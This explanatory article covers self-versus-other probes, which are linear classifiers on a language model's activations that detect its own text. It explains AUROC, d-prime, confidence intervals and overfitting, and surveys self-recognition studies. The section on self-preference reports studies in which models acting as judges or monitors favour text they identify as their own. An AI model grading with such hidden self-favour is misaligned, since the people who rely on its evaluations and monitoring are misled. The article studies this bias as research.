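# AUROC of self-versus-other probes as a measure of whether a language model separates its own text from other text

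## What a self-versus-other probe is

A self-versus-other probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a particular language model wrote a text, using only the model's internal activations as it processes the text. Researchers train the probe on texts whose source they know, then test it on texts it was not trained on. They usually report its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen text by the model a higher score than a randomly chosen text from another source. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Below, "own text" means text that the model under study generated, and "other text" means text from any other source, human or model.

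### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains for readers outside machine learning, the tokens pass through several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state for every position in the sequence. This state, usually called an activation, is a vector, or list of numbers, with some thousands of entries in models of the size these studies use. A mechanism called attention lets each position's state draw on the states at all earlier positions but not later ones. The activation at the third token can therefore reflect only the first three tokens, while the activation at the last token can reflect the whole text. The model predicts the next token from the last position's state after the final layer, and it writes by repeating this process, adding one token each time.

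Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to that vector. This running sum, carried from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream, and most probes take their activations from it. Li, Li and colleagues point out in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) that later computation reads these states through linear maps, which are weighted sums of their entries. A linear classifier is therefore the natural choice of probe, because it tests for information in a form that the rest of the network could use. A probe alone cannot show whether the network does use it.

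### Building the probe

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, used a recipe plain enough to serve as the standard case.

1. Collect own and other texts. They took 8,192 short BBC news articles from XL-Sum, a public dataset that pairs each article with a summary by a human writer, and had the model write its own summary of one or two sentences. The model's summaries were the own texts and the human summaries the other texts.
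2. Pass every text back through the same model. The model writes nothing on this second pass. It only processes the tokens, and the researcher records the activations at one layer. Ardoin and his co-authors chose that layer separately for each model, somewhere near the middle.
3. Reduce each text to one vector. A text of n tokens yields n activations h₁ to hₙ, and the simplest summary is their average, r = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.
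4. Fit a linear classifier. It learns a list of weights w and an offset b so that the score s = w · r + b comes out high for own text and low for other text. They used linear discriminant analysis, which derives the weights from the average of each class and the spread around those averages, and fitted it on 80% of the data.
5. Score the remaining 20%, which played no part in the fitting, and compute the AUROC from those scores.

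The probe has to be tested on texts it wasn't trained on, because it can fit the training texts without finding a real difference between self and other. If each text is a vector of 4,000 numbers and there are only 2,000 training texts, some linear classifier will almost always separate the training texts perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random.

Many other studies fit a logistic regression, which turns the same score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) used that form to detect hallucinations rather than authorship. Studies also take activations from different positions, which changes what the probe can find. Laubrock gave the model a text followed by a question about whether a human or an AI wrote it, and took the activation at the last position, where the answer forms. That vector can hold traces of the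 question as well as of the text. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, took activations from the final ten tokens of each text and subtracted the average for human text from the average for the model's own text, which gives a direction without any fitting. They used 290 pairs on which the model had already answered the authorship question correctly both times, so the direction may reflect the model's verdict as much as the source of the text.

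Researchers must also choose whether to give the model the prompt that produced the text or the text alone. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so running the prompt and the text through the model together reproduces the activations it had while writing. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* relies on this fact. For other text, the same procedure gives the activations the model would have had if it had been made to output those words. A probe in this setting can detect a mismatch between what the model was about to write and what came next. Without the prompt, the activations are no longer those the model had while writing, so any signal has to come from the text itself. Ardoin and colleagues ran their probe both ways on four models of one to eight billion parameters, and its AUROC stayed above 0.98 in every case. All their other texts were written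 by humans, though, so we can't tell from these results whether the probe detected one particular model's writing or machine writing in general.

### Self-recognition without a self

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-recognition as a language model's ability to distinguish its own outputs from texts by other models or by humans. They use "self" to mean only that the same underlying model produced the text, perhaps under a quite different prompt, and they do not claim that the model has any notion of itself. A model given its own summary in a new conversation has no record of having written it and can rely only on regularities in the text, so *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test suite for language models, calls the task "amnesic".

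Ackerman and Panickssery use a stricter definition. They reserve "true" self-recognition for cases where the model knows its own writing style, not cases where it merely notices that two sets of texts differ or that one looks more human. A probe doesn't meet even the looser definition, because the model only supplies the vectors that the researcher's classifier, fitted on labelled examples, uses to tell the texts apart.

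Self-recognition is a practical concern because developers use language models to score answers, rank competing systems and monitor other models, and a model that grades text may favour its own. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, to make them better or worse at recognising their own summaries. The models' preference for those summaries increased linearly with their ability to recognise them. The researchers note that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

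St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trained three models to recognise their own text and then used them as judges on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge ranks competing models' answers. In the training condition with the largest effect, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own text up by 0.76 rank positions on average and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B moved its own text down in most conditions. When GPT-OSS 20B was trained to identify Qwen's text as its own, it moved Qwen's text up by 1.14 positions. This fits the idea that a judge favours text it identifies as its own, although the training may also have simply taught the model to pick Qwen's text.

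### Why not simply ask the model?

In one of the first studies, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles, then tested in two formats whether each model could recognize its own summaries. In the pairwise format, the model saw two summaries and had to say which was its own. In the individual format, it saw one summary and answered yes or no. They asked every pairwise question twice, with the order swapped, to account for order effects. Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the order changed, and GPT-4 did so in 25%. GPT-4 reached 73.5% accuracy in telling its summaries from those of the other two models and of humans, while Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from human ones. In the individual format, only GPT-4 did better than trivially, and it rarely answered yes, even for its own summaries.

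Three months later, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*. They adapted the security questions that banks use. Each of ten models wrote questions whose answers should reveal which model wrote them, all ten answered them, and each model then had to pick its own answer from two, three or five candidates. Some models did well on some questions, often because their answers had a distinctive preamble, refusal or formatting, but no model recognised itself consistently. Instead, the models consistently chose the answers of stronger models. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. The pattern was much the same when the models were asked which answer they preferred, with no mention of authorship.

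The two results conflict less than they seem to, because human text was the easiest contrast for all three models in the first study and the second study included no human text. St. Amand and colleagues later tested between 13 and 21 models on several versions of the task and found that accuracy varied with the format, the kind of text, and whether the candidate text was presented as pasted in by a user or as the model's own earlier turn. Accuracy was higher on pairwise questions than on individual ones, and models tended to label the better text as their own in every version. Most models still scored somewhat above chance against other models of equal general ability, so this tendency does not fully explain their accuracy.

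The most negative behavioural result comes from *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, October 2025). Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words, and every model was shown every text. The first task was to answer yes or no to whether it had written the text. Only a tenth of the texts were the model's own, so always answering no would be 90% accurate. The models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Accuracy below 90% doesn't by itself show that a model can't recognise its own text. A model that said yes to 70% of its own texts and 20% of the others would clearly be able to tell them apart, but its accuracy would be 79%. That model would score 40% on F1, which penalises both missing its own texts and claiming others, whereas all ten models scored below 30%.

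In the second task, the model had to name the author from a list of all ten models. Accuracy was between 10% and 11% at both lengths, about what guessing would give (10%). Only four models named themselves as the author of any 500-word text, and only five did for any 100-word text. The models attributed 94.0% of the 100-word texts and 97.7% of the 500-word texts to GPT or Claude models, which wrote 40% of each set.

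A model that never names itself as the author scores near the floor even if it can distinguish its own text, which is the main reason to probe its internal activations. Its answers depend both on what it has picked up from the text and on its policy about answering. GPT-5 is an extreme case. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of computer code, it claimed none of 1,668 samples. In the test by Bai and colleagues, its written reasoning leaned towards "no" on the ground that claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea. Such answers can't show whether GPT-5 distinguishes its own text.

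Indirect measurements already suggest that models have some information about a text's origin even when they refuse to identify it. In a pilot test by Laubrock, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged German chat messages, some written by students and some by these two models. GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Their confidence ratings were more informative, and those of Claude Opus 4.6 ranked AI messages above human ones with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the wording of the prompt. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a model spreads its next-token predictions less widely when it processes its own text than when it processes another model's, a difference that can be measured without asking the model a question.

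A probe goes further and uses the model's activations instead of its answer. In the open-weight models that Laubrock studied, probes separated human from AI text well where the models' answers did not. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases also separated the texts well, so a probe may need very little information to do well. Probing also requires access to the activations, and Davidson and colleagues chose a purely behavioural test partly because most developers of leading models do not release the weights. Probe results therefore come largely from open models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, many of them small, while much of the behavioural evidence concerns commercial systems whose activations outsiders cannot access.

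## What AUROC measures and why chance is 0.5

To classify texts from a probe's scores, the researcher chooses a threshold and labels every text that scores above it "own". Accuracy therefore depends partly on that threshold, whereas AUROC summarizes how well the scores separate the two classes across all thresholds.

### The ROC curve

Suppose a probe gives four of the model's own texts the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and four texts from other sources the scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If texts scoring above 0.75 are classified as the model's own, the probe correctly classifies one of the model's texts and three of the others, so its accuracy is four out of eight, or 50%. With the same scores but a threshold of 0.55, it correctly classifies three texts from each group, and its accuracy is 75%.

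At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of the model's own texts that score above it, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that do. Both rates rise from 0 to 1 as the threshold falls.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
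| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 62.5% |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 62.5% |
| 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It starts at the bottom left, where the probe labels no text as the model's own, and ends at the top right, where it labels every text as the model's own. A perfect probe's curve goes straight up to the top left corner, then right. AUROC is the area under the curve as a share of the unit square.

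In the example, the curve goes up by a quarter each time the threshold passes one of the model's own texts and right by a quarter each time it passes one of the other texts. The area under the curve consists of four columns, each a quarter wide, one for each of the other texts. The column for the other text at 0.8 is a quarter high, because one of the model's four own texts scores above 0.8. The column for the other text at 0.5 is three quarters high, and the last two columns have height 1. The area is ¼ × (¼ + ¾ + 1 + 1) = 0.75.

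### The area as a probability

The height of each column is the share of own texts that outscore one other text. Averaging the columns therefore gives the share of own–other pairs in which the own text scores higher. Counting pairs directly confirms this. The own text at 0.9 outscores all four other texts, those at 0.7 and 0.6 outscore three each, and the one at 0.4 outscores two, for a total of 12 of 16 pairs, or 0.75.

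When an own text and an other text have the same score, the threshold passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally. Half of that pair's cell then lies under the curve, so a tie counts half. For m own texts with scores s and n other texts with scores t, the general formula is

AUROC = (number of pairs with s > t + ½ × number of pairs with s = t) / (m × n).

The numerator is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than values in another. This test is also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained the connection between U and the area under the curve to readers in radiology. In that setting, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen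 patient without it.

### Why uninformative scores give 0.5

Scores carry no information about the source if own and other texts have the same distribution of scores. Take the score S of a random own text and the score T of a random other text. Both are independent draws from one distribution, so exchanging them changes nothing, and P(S > T) = P(T > S). One of the two must be larger unless they tie, which gives

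P(S > T) + P(T > S) + P(S = T) = 1.

Replacing P(T > S) with P(S > T) and dividing by two gives

P(S > T) + ½ P(S = T) = ½.

The left side is the AUROC. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the number of texts of each kind. It also holds for a probe that gives every text the same score, since every pair is then a tie. However, 0.5 is an expected value, and the AUROC of a small sample can be far from it. With four texts of each kind, random scores give an AUROC of 0.75 or more about 17% of the time.

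An AUROC of 0.5 rules out a general tendency for the model's own text to score higher or lower than other text, but it does not rule out every difference. If the own texts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other texts score 0.6, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.4, the own text has the higher score in 8 of 16 pairs and the AUROC is 0.5. Yet two thresholds would separate the groups perfectly, because every own text scores outside the range of the other texts. Something similar could happen if the other texts came from two sources, one scoring below the model's own text and one above.

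### Why the measure suits self-recognition

Many models are biased against labeling a text as their own. If this bias lowers every score by the same amount, it doesn't change the AUROC. Subtracting 0.5 from each of the eight scores in the example leaves no score above a threshold of 0.5, so every text is classified as "not mine". But the order of the texts is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.75. Any other change that preserves the order of the scores also leaves the AUROC unchanged.

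This requires graded scores. One way to get them from a model's answers is to read the probability of each possible answer instead of the answer itself. Laubrock asked models whether a human or an AI wrote each text, and used the log probability of "AI" minus that of "human" as the score. In 23 of 36 conditions with a plain prompt, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. The answers could also depend heavily on which option the prompt named first. OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter open model, called 89% of the short chat messages AI-written with one order and none of them with the other. The probabilities still ranked the texts, so he could compute an AUROC from them.

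If only yes-or-no answers are available, the ROC curve has a single point between its two ends, and the area under it is (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2. The hypothetical model in the previous section, with rates of 70% and 20%, therefore has an AUROC of (1 + 0.7 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.75. A model that always says no has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because its answers never vary, although its accuracy in that test was higher. A graded score from the same model might give a higher AUROC.

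AUROC also doesn't depend on the proportions of the two classes. Each rate is calculated from only one class, so doubling the number of other texts doesn't change the expected AUROC. Laubrock's chat collection had 239 AI messages and 61 human ones. A classifier that labeled every message as AI would have been right 80% of the time, but its AUROC would have been 0.5. The imbalance affects only how precisely AUROC can be estimated, because the smaller class limits that precision.

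AUROC does, however, depend on the mix of other texts. AUROC against a mixed set is the average of the AUROCs against each source, weighted by that source's share of the set. If a probe scores 0.98 against human text and 0.60 against text by other models, its AUROC is 0.79 when the other texts are half human and half machine. The same probe scores 0.94 when 90% of them are human.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare scores on different scales, such as those from probes at two layers. It can also be computed from human ratings. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues, 2024), 428 people rated relationship advice by humans and by GPT-4 on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". Each text's score was its average rating. The AUROC was 0.83 when the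 human writers and GPT-4 received ordinary instructions, and 0.62 when both were told to sound human. Kleinberg and colleagues chose AUROC because it doesn't require them to decide where on the rating scale "human" begins.

A fair comparison of AUROCs still requires the same texts. On Laubrock's chat messages, human readers did better than EditLens, a detector trained on English text, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.57. Two models' self-versus-other AUROCs are harder to compare because each model's own text is the positive class, so the model with the higher AUROC may just have a more distinctive style.

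### Accuracy on pairs

If a model in the pairwise format always chooses the text with the higher score and guesses at random when the scores tie, its expected accuracy on random pairs equals the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.75 therefore means that the model chooses correctly in three out of four pairs on average.

Most pairwise tests, though, compare two answers to the same prompt rather than random pairs, as Davidson and colleagues did with their security questions. Suppose the eight scores in the example come from four prompts, with own-text and other-text scores of 0.9 and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, and 0.4 and 0.2. The own text scores higher for every prompt, so pairwise accuracy is 100%, while the AUROC over all texts is 0.75. Some prompts produce higher scores than others, and comparing within a prompt removes that variation. If the same scores were paired differently, accuracy could be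 as low as 50%.

A model that is given both texts in a pair may compare them in ways that a score for one text can't capture, or it may tend to choose whichever text comes first. So 75% accuracy on matched pairs and an AUROC of 0.75 on single texts can reflect different abilities.

### From AUROC to d′

Psychologists use a measure related to AUROC called d′ ("d-prime"). It comes from signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity (how well they tell signal from noise) from their criterion (how readily they report a signal). d′ measures sensitivity as the distance between the average scores of the two classes, in units of their standard deviation.

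To connect it with AUROC, assume that own and other scores both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that their averages differ by d′. The difference between a random own score and a random other score is then also normal, with an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2), and therefore d′ = √2 · z(AUROC).

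Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its inverse. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0. For an AUROC of 0.75, z is about 0.674 and d′ is about 0.95. An AUROC of 0.90 gives a d′ of 1.81, and 0.99 gives 3.29. If the scores are not normal, the formula still rescales the AUROC, but the result no longer measures the distance between the averages.

Rescaling AUROC to d′ is useful near the top of the range, where AUROCs are close together. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about as much d′ as going from 0.50 to 0.61. Laubrock reports most of his results as d′, which the formula converts back to AUROC. His probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on chat messages cut to 25 words and 2.66 on newspaper segments, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.83 and 0.97.

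Perfect separation would make d′ infinite, so researchers have to cap it. Laubrock limits the AUROC to 1 − 1/(2m) before converting it, where m is the number of texts in the smaller class. The highest possible d′ is 3.73 for his textbook summaries, with 119 texts in each class, and 3.14 for his newspaper segments, with 38 in the smaller class. Perfect separation therefore gives a lower d′ on the newspaper segments than on the textbook summaries.

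### Values below 0.5

An AUROC below 0.5 means the scores rank pairs of texts in the wrong order more often than the right one. These scores still carry information, because reversing them turns an AUROC of 0.20 into 0.80. In Laubrock's pilot test, GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings had AUROCs between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the wording of the prompt. At 0.20, a human message ranks as more AI-like than an AI message in four pairs out of five.

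A bias towards one answer cannot push AUROC below 0.5, because a general preference for "human" moves all the scores in the same direction and leaves their order unchanged. To fall reliably below 0.5, the judge has to respond in the wrong direction to a real difference between the classes. The post-trained version of Qwen3 8B did so on Laubrock's newspaper segments, with a d′ of −1.01 or −1.30 depending on the prompt format (AUROCs of about 0.24 and 0.18). On the chat messages, Laubrock could partly identify the reason. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, but the AI messages in that collection relied more on verbs and had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones.

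A model can have an AUROC below 0.5 without giving many wrong verdicts. If it labels every text as human-written, its verdicts don't rank the texts, and the reversed ranking appears only in the probabilities behind those verdicts.

A probe's AUROC can also fall below 0.5, usually because the test texts differ from the training texts. When Laubrock trained probes on newspaper segments and applied them unchanged to chat messages, the median d′ for two Gemma models was −0.46, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.37. Features that marked AI text in the newspaper segments were associated with human text in the chats instead.

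The researcher has to decide whether a higher score means self or other using the training texts, before looking at the test results. Reversing any test result below 0.5 and reporting the higher number raises the chance level, because random error can then only push the figure up. With four texts on each side, random scores would average 0.675 after such reversals.

### High AUROC with few detections

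The main objection to AUROC, which comes from research on AI-text detectors, is that it gives equal weight to all parts of the ROC curve. A university that screens essays can tolerate very few false accusations, so only the far left of the curve, where false positives are rare, matters to it. AUROC also counts thresholds at which the detector would flag half of all innocent students.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect none of the model's own texts at a low false positive rate. For example, suppose a probe scores 100 own texts and 100 other texts. Two of the other texts get the highest scores, and the remaining 98 score below every own text. The AUROC is 0.98. A false positive rate of 1% allows only one other text above the threshold, so the threshold has to be above the second one's score, and no own text passes.

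Real detectors come close to this. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026) tested two detectors on human and AI text. One was Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples and compares how predictable a text is to two similar language models. The other was a classifier made by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on labelled text. The table compares some of the results with the detection rate that the AUROC would imply if the scores followed the normal distributions assumed for d′.

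| AI text | Detector | AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives | Implied by normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, academic | Trained classifier | 0.99 | 99% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5, academic | Binoculars | 0.99 | 62% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, academic | Binoculars | 0.93 | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, academic | Binoculars | 0.88 | 0% | 25% |
| o4-mini, academic | Binoculars | 0.80 | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1, creative | Binoculars | 0.91 | 27% | 33% |

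The two detectors have the same AUROC on GPT-3.5's academic text, but one misses 1% of it and the other misses 38%. Binoculars also detects more of GPT-4.1's creative writing than of its academic text, despite a slightly lower AUROC on the creative writing. The detection rates of zero are well below what normal distributions would give, which suggests that a small share of the human academic texts had scores as extreme as those of any AI text. The d′ formula can't show this because its only input is the AUROC.

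In response, *Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) proposes a weighted AUROC. It averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates, but the weight halves with every five percentage points of false positives. On human texts rephrased by the model Qwen-7B, the detector Binoculars had an ordinary AUROC of 0.855 and a weighted one of 0.352. Another detector, Radar, ranked below Binoculars on ordinary AUROC (0.837) but above it on weighted AUROC (0.507). Uninformative scores would get a weighted AUROC of about 0.07 instead of 0.5.

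The objection is right for a detector in use, where the detection rate at a stated false positive rate is the better figure. It matters less for most self-versus-other probes, because the researcher usually wants to know whether the activations separate the model's own text from other text at all. An AUROC reliably above 0.5 shows that they do, wherever on the curve the separation occurs. Even Binoculars' AUROC of 0.80 on o4-mini's academic text, which is too low to justify accusing a student, shows that the two kinds of text differ in predictability.

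Detection rates at very low false positive rates are also hard to estimate. David trained a detector on text from eight models three times, changing only the random seed. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the three versions detected 8%, 16% and 90% of GPT-4o's texts. Probe studies often use far fewer texts than David did. Laubrock's newspaper set has 38 human segments, so one false positive gives a rate of 2.6%, and a rate of 1% can't be measured. The objection applies fully if someone wants to use a probe as a monitor, for example to flag when a model is grading its own answer.

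### Calibration

AUROC also does not measure calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a calibrated probe gives each text in a group a 0.9 probability of being the model's own, about nine in ten of them are. Halving all eight scores in the worked example would leave the AUROC at 0.75, but the original and halved scores could not both be calibrated.

Calibration depends on the class proportions, which do not affect AUROC. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 gives a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.25. At these rates, 75% of the texts scoring above the threshold are the model's own if half of all texts are, but only 25% if one in ten is.

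Laubrock tested whether models adjust their answers to such proportions by stating in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. When the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge would raise its log-odds for "AI" by ln 16, or about 2.77, for every text. Base models, which had not been trained as assistants, shifted by less, and most post-trained models shifted by more. An equal shift for every text leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC is the same whether a judge adjusts correctly or far too much. A researcher who wants to read a probe's output as a probability has to check it separately, on texts in the proportions expected in use.

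## When a measured AUROC is above chance

A probe can score above 0.5 on activations that carry no information about who wrote a text. This can happen by luck in a small sample. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites results in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on small two-class data sets with meaningless labels. Such scores also occur systematically when a researcher tests a probe on texts too closely related to its training texts, or tries many probes and reports the best one.

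### Sampling error

When scores carry no information about the source, every ordering of the own and other texts is equally likely. The measured AUROC then varies around 0.5. With n₁ own texts and n₀ other texts, its standard error is

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀)).

Dowding and Haufe (2017), in *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics*, get this from the variance of the Mann–Whitney U statistic under no separation, which is n₁n₀(n₁ + n₀ + 1)/12. Dividing that by (n₁n₀)² gives the variance of the AUROC. The distribution is close to normal once there are about 20 texts in total, which gives these ranges:

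| Texts per class | Standard error | Middle 95% of AUROCs under no separation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

An AUROC of 0.58 is therefore unremarkable with 50 texts per class but more than four standard errors above chance with 500. For the 61 human and 239 AI messages in Laubrock's chat collection, the standard error is 0.041, and adding more AI messages alone could not bring it below 0.037.

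The formula assumes that own and other scores have the same distribution, which is a stricter condition than an AUROC of 0.5. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated two groups of 1,000 scores with the same centre, one tightly clustered and one widely spread. The true AUROC was 0.5, but the measured AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.0155, compared with 0.0129 from the formula. In the extreme case, all own texts have nearly the same score, and the AUROC is the share of other texts that score below it. Its standard error is then 0.5/√n₀, or 0.071 for 50 other texts.

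To put an interval around an AUROC that isn't 0.5, researchers often use an approximation from Hanley and McNeil. For a measured AUROC of A, the variance is

[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). At A = 0.5 this reduces to the formula above. With 50 texts per class, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.049 and a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.85. At 0.95 the standard error is only 0.023.

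### Texts that share a source

These formulas treat every text as an independent observation. Many datasets contain several texts per prompt or source document, and such texts tend to get similar scores. Suppose the 50 own texts are ten near-copies from each of five prompts, and the 50 other texts are grouped the same way. If every text in a group gets the same score, each class has only five independent observations, and the standard error under no separation is 0.19 instead of 0.058.

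A grouped bootstrap accounts for this. The researcher randomly draws source groups, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, then recomputes the AUROC using the scores of all texts in the drawn groups. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the recomputed values form the interval. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, resamples questions rather than answers for this reason.

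The bootstrap fails when the measured AUROC is 1. If each of the model's own texts scores higher than all the texts from other sources, the same is true in every resample, so the interval runs from 1 to 1 however few texts there are. The bootstrap also can't reveal mistakes in how the researcher ran the model. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe on Mistral 7B that had an AUROC of 0.534 with an interval of 0.48 to 0.59, which looked like a null result. The code had inserted the start-of-input token twice, and correcting this changed both the selected layer and the AUROC.

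### Comparing two AUROCs

A researcher may want to compare a probe with another probe, or with a classifier that uses only word counts. If both score the same texts, their errors are correlated, because a text that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Comparing their separate confidence intervals ignores this correlation and usually makes the difference in AUROC look less certain than it is.

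DeLong's test accounts for the correlation. For each own text, it computes the share of other texts that the own text outscores, and for each other text, the share of own texts that outscore it. The variation in these shares gives the variance of each AUROC, and how they vary together across the two probes gives the covariance. The test divides the difference in AUROC by √(variance₁ + variance₂ − 2 × covariance) and compares the result with a standard normal distribution.

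The covariance between two AUROCs can determine whether their difference is strong or weak evidence. If AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.83 each have a standard error of 0.05 and their errors are independent, the difference is 1.1 times its standard error, which is weak evidence. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 2.5 times its standard error. When the two conditions use different texts, there is no covariance to subtract. Kleinberg and colleagues used different texts when they compared their readers' AUROCs of 0.83 (interval 0.78 to 0.88) and 0.62 (0.56 to 0.68) for two kinds of writing instructions. DeLong's test gave a statistic of 7.05, far beyond what chance would produce.

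In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) stress that DeLong's test compares two fixed classifiers on data that neither was trained on. Used that way, it works well even on small samples. In their simulations with 50 cases per class and no true difference, the test gave a significant result about 5% of the time, as it should.

Researchers who use cross-validation break this condition. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the texts into ten parts and train ten probes, each on nine parts and tested on the tenth, so every text is used to test one probe and train the other nine. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) added equal but independent label noise to two copies of a dataset, so that classifiers trained on them had the same expected performance.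 DeLong's test still found a significant difference 21% of the time, and 77% of the time when they repeated the cross-validation 30 times. Using a single test set that is kept out of all training avoids this problem, but it still only compares two particular probes. To find out whether layer 20 generally supports better probes than layer 10, researchers would need to retrain the probes on different samples of text.

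### Overfitting

A linear probe can separate its training texts perfectly even on random labels, because it usually has more weights than there are texts. It separates n texts perfectly if its weights w satisfy the n equations w · rᵢ = yᵢ, where rᵢ is the vector for text i and yᵢ is 1 for own text and −1 for other text. If the vectors have at least n entries and none is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for every set of labels. Even with somewhat more texts than entries, perfect separation on random labels remains likely, so only scores on held-out texts are informative.

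The held-out score has a smaller, downward bias. Chen and colleagues simulated a classifier with 15 variables whose best possible AUROC was 0.841. On average, its AUROC was higher than that on its training data and lower on new data, because a classifier fitted to a finite sample never finds exactly the best weights. A probe trained on a hundred texts may therefore miss a difference that one trained on ten thousand would find, so a held-out AUROC near 0.5 is weak evidence that there is no difference.

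Held-out texts also don't provide a valid test if they influenced an earlier step. *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026) tried to predict patients' response to cancer treatment. An early analysis corrected for differences between hospitals' data before splitting the data, and the apparent AUROC was 0.995. The final analysis refitted every such step on the training fold alone. For a probe, choosing which activation dimensions to keep and removing directions that seem unrelated to authorship also need to be done using only the training texts.

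### Shuffled labels and control tasks

To find out what AUROC a procedure gives when the labels are unrelated to the texts, a researcher can shuffle the labels and rerun the whole analysis, many times over. Each rerun has to include any selection of features or layers, because a bias in an omitted step won't show up in the shuffled scores. The real AUROC should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

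Checking a score against chance takes more care when the probe is built without fitting. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a direction that is the average difference between the activations for two versions of the same 204 questions. Its check flips the sign of each question's difference at random before averaging, which removes the direction's meaning and keeps everything else, then scores the flipped directions on the same test set with its true labels. If the two test classes differ strongly in format, even a meaningless direction can partly separate them, so the floor set by the flipped directions may be well above chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below the floor of 0.220. The same check would suit the direction that Ackerman and Panickssery made by subtracting average activations.

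A control task is a harder test because its labels are random but learnable. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for probes that predict each word's part of speech. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these tags on new sentences only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

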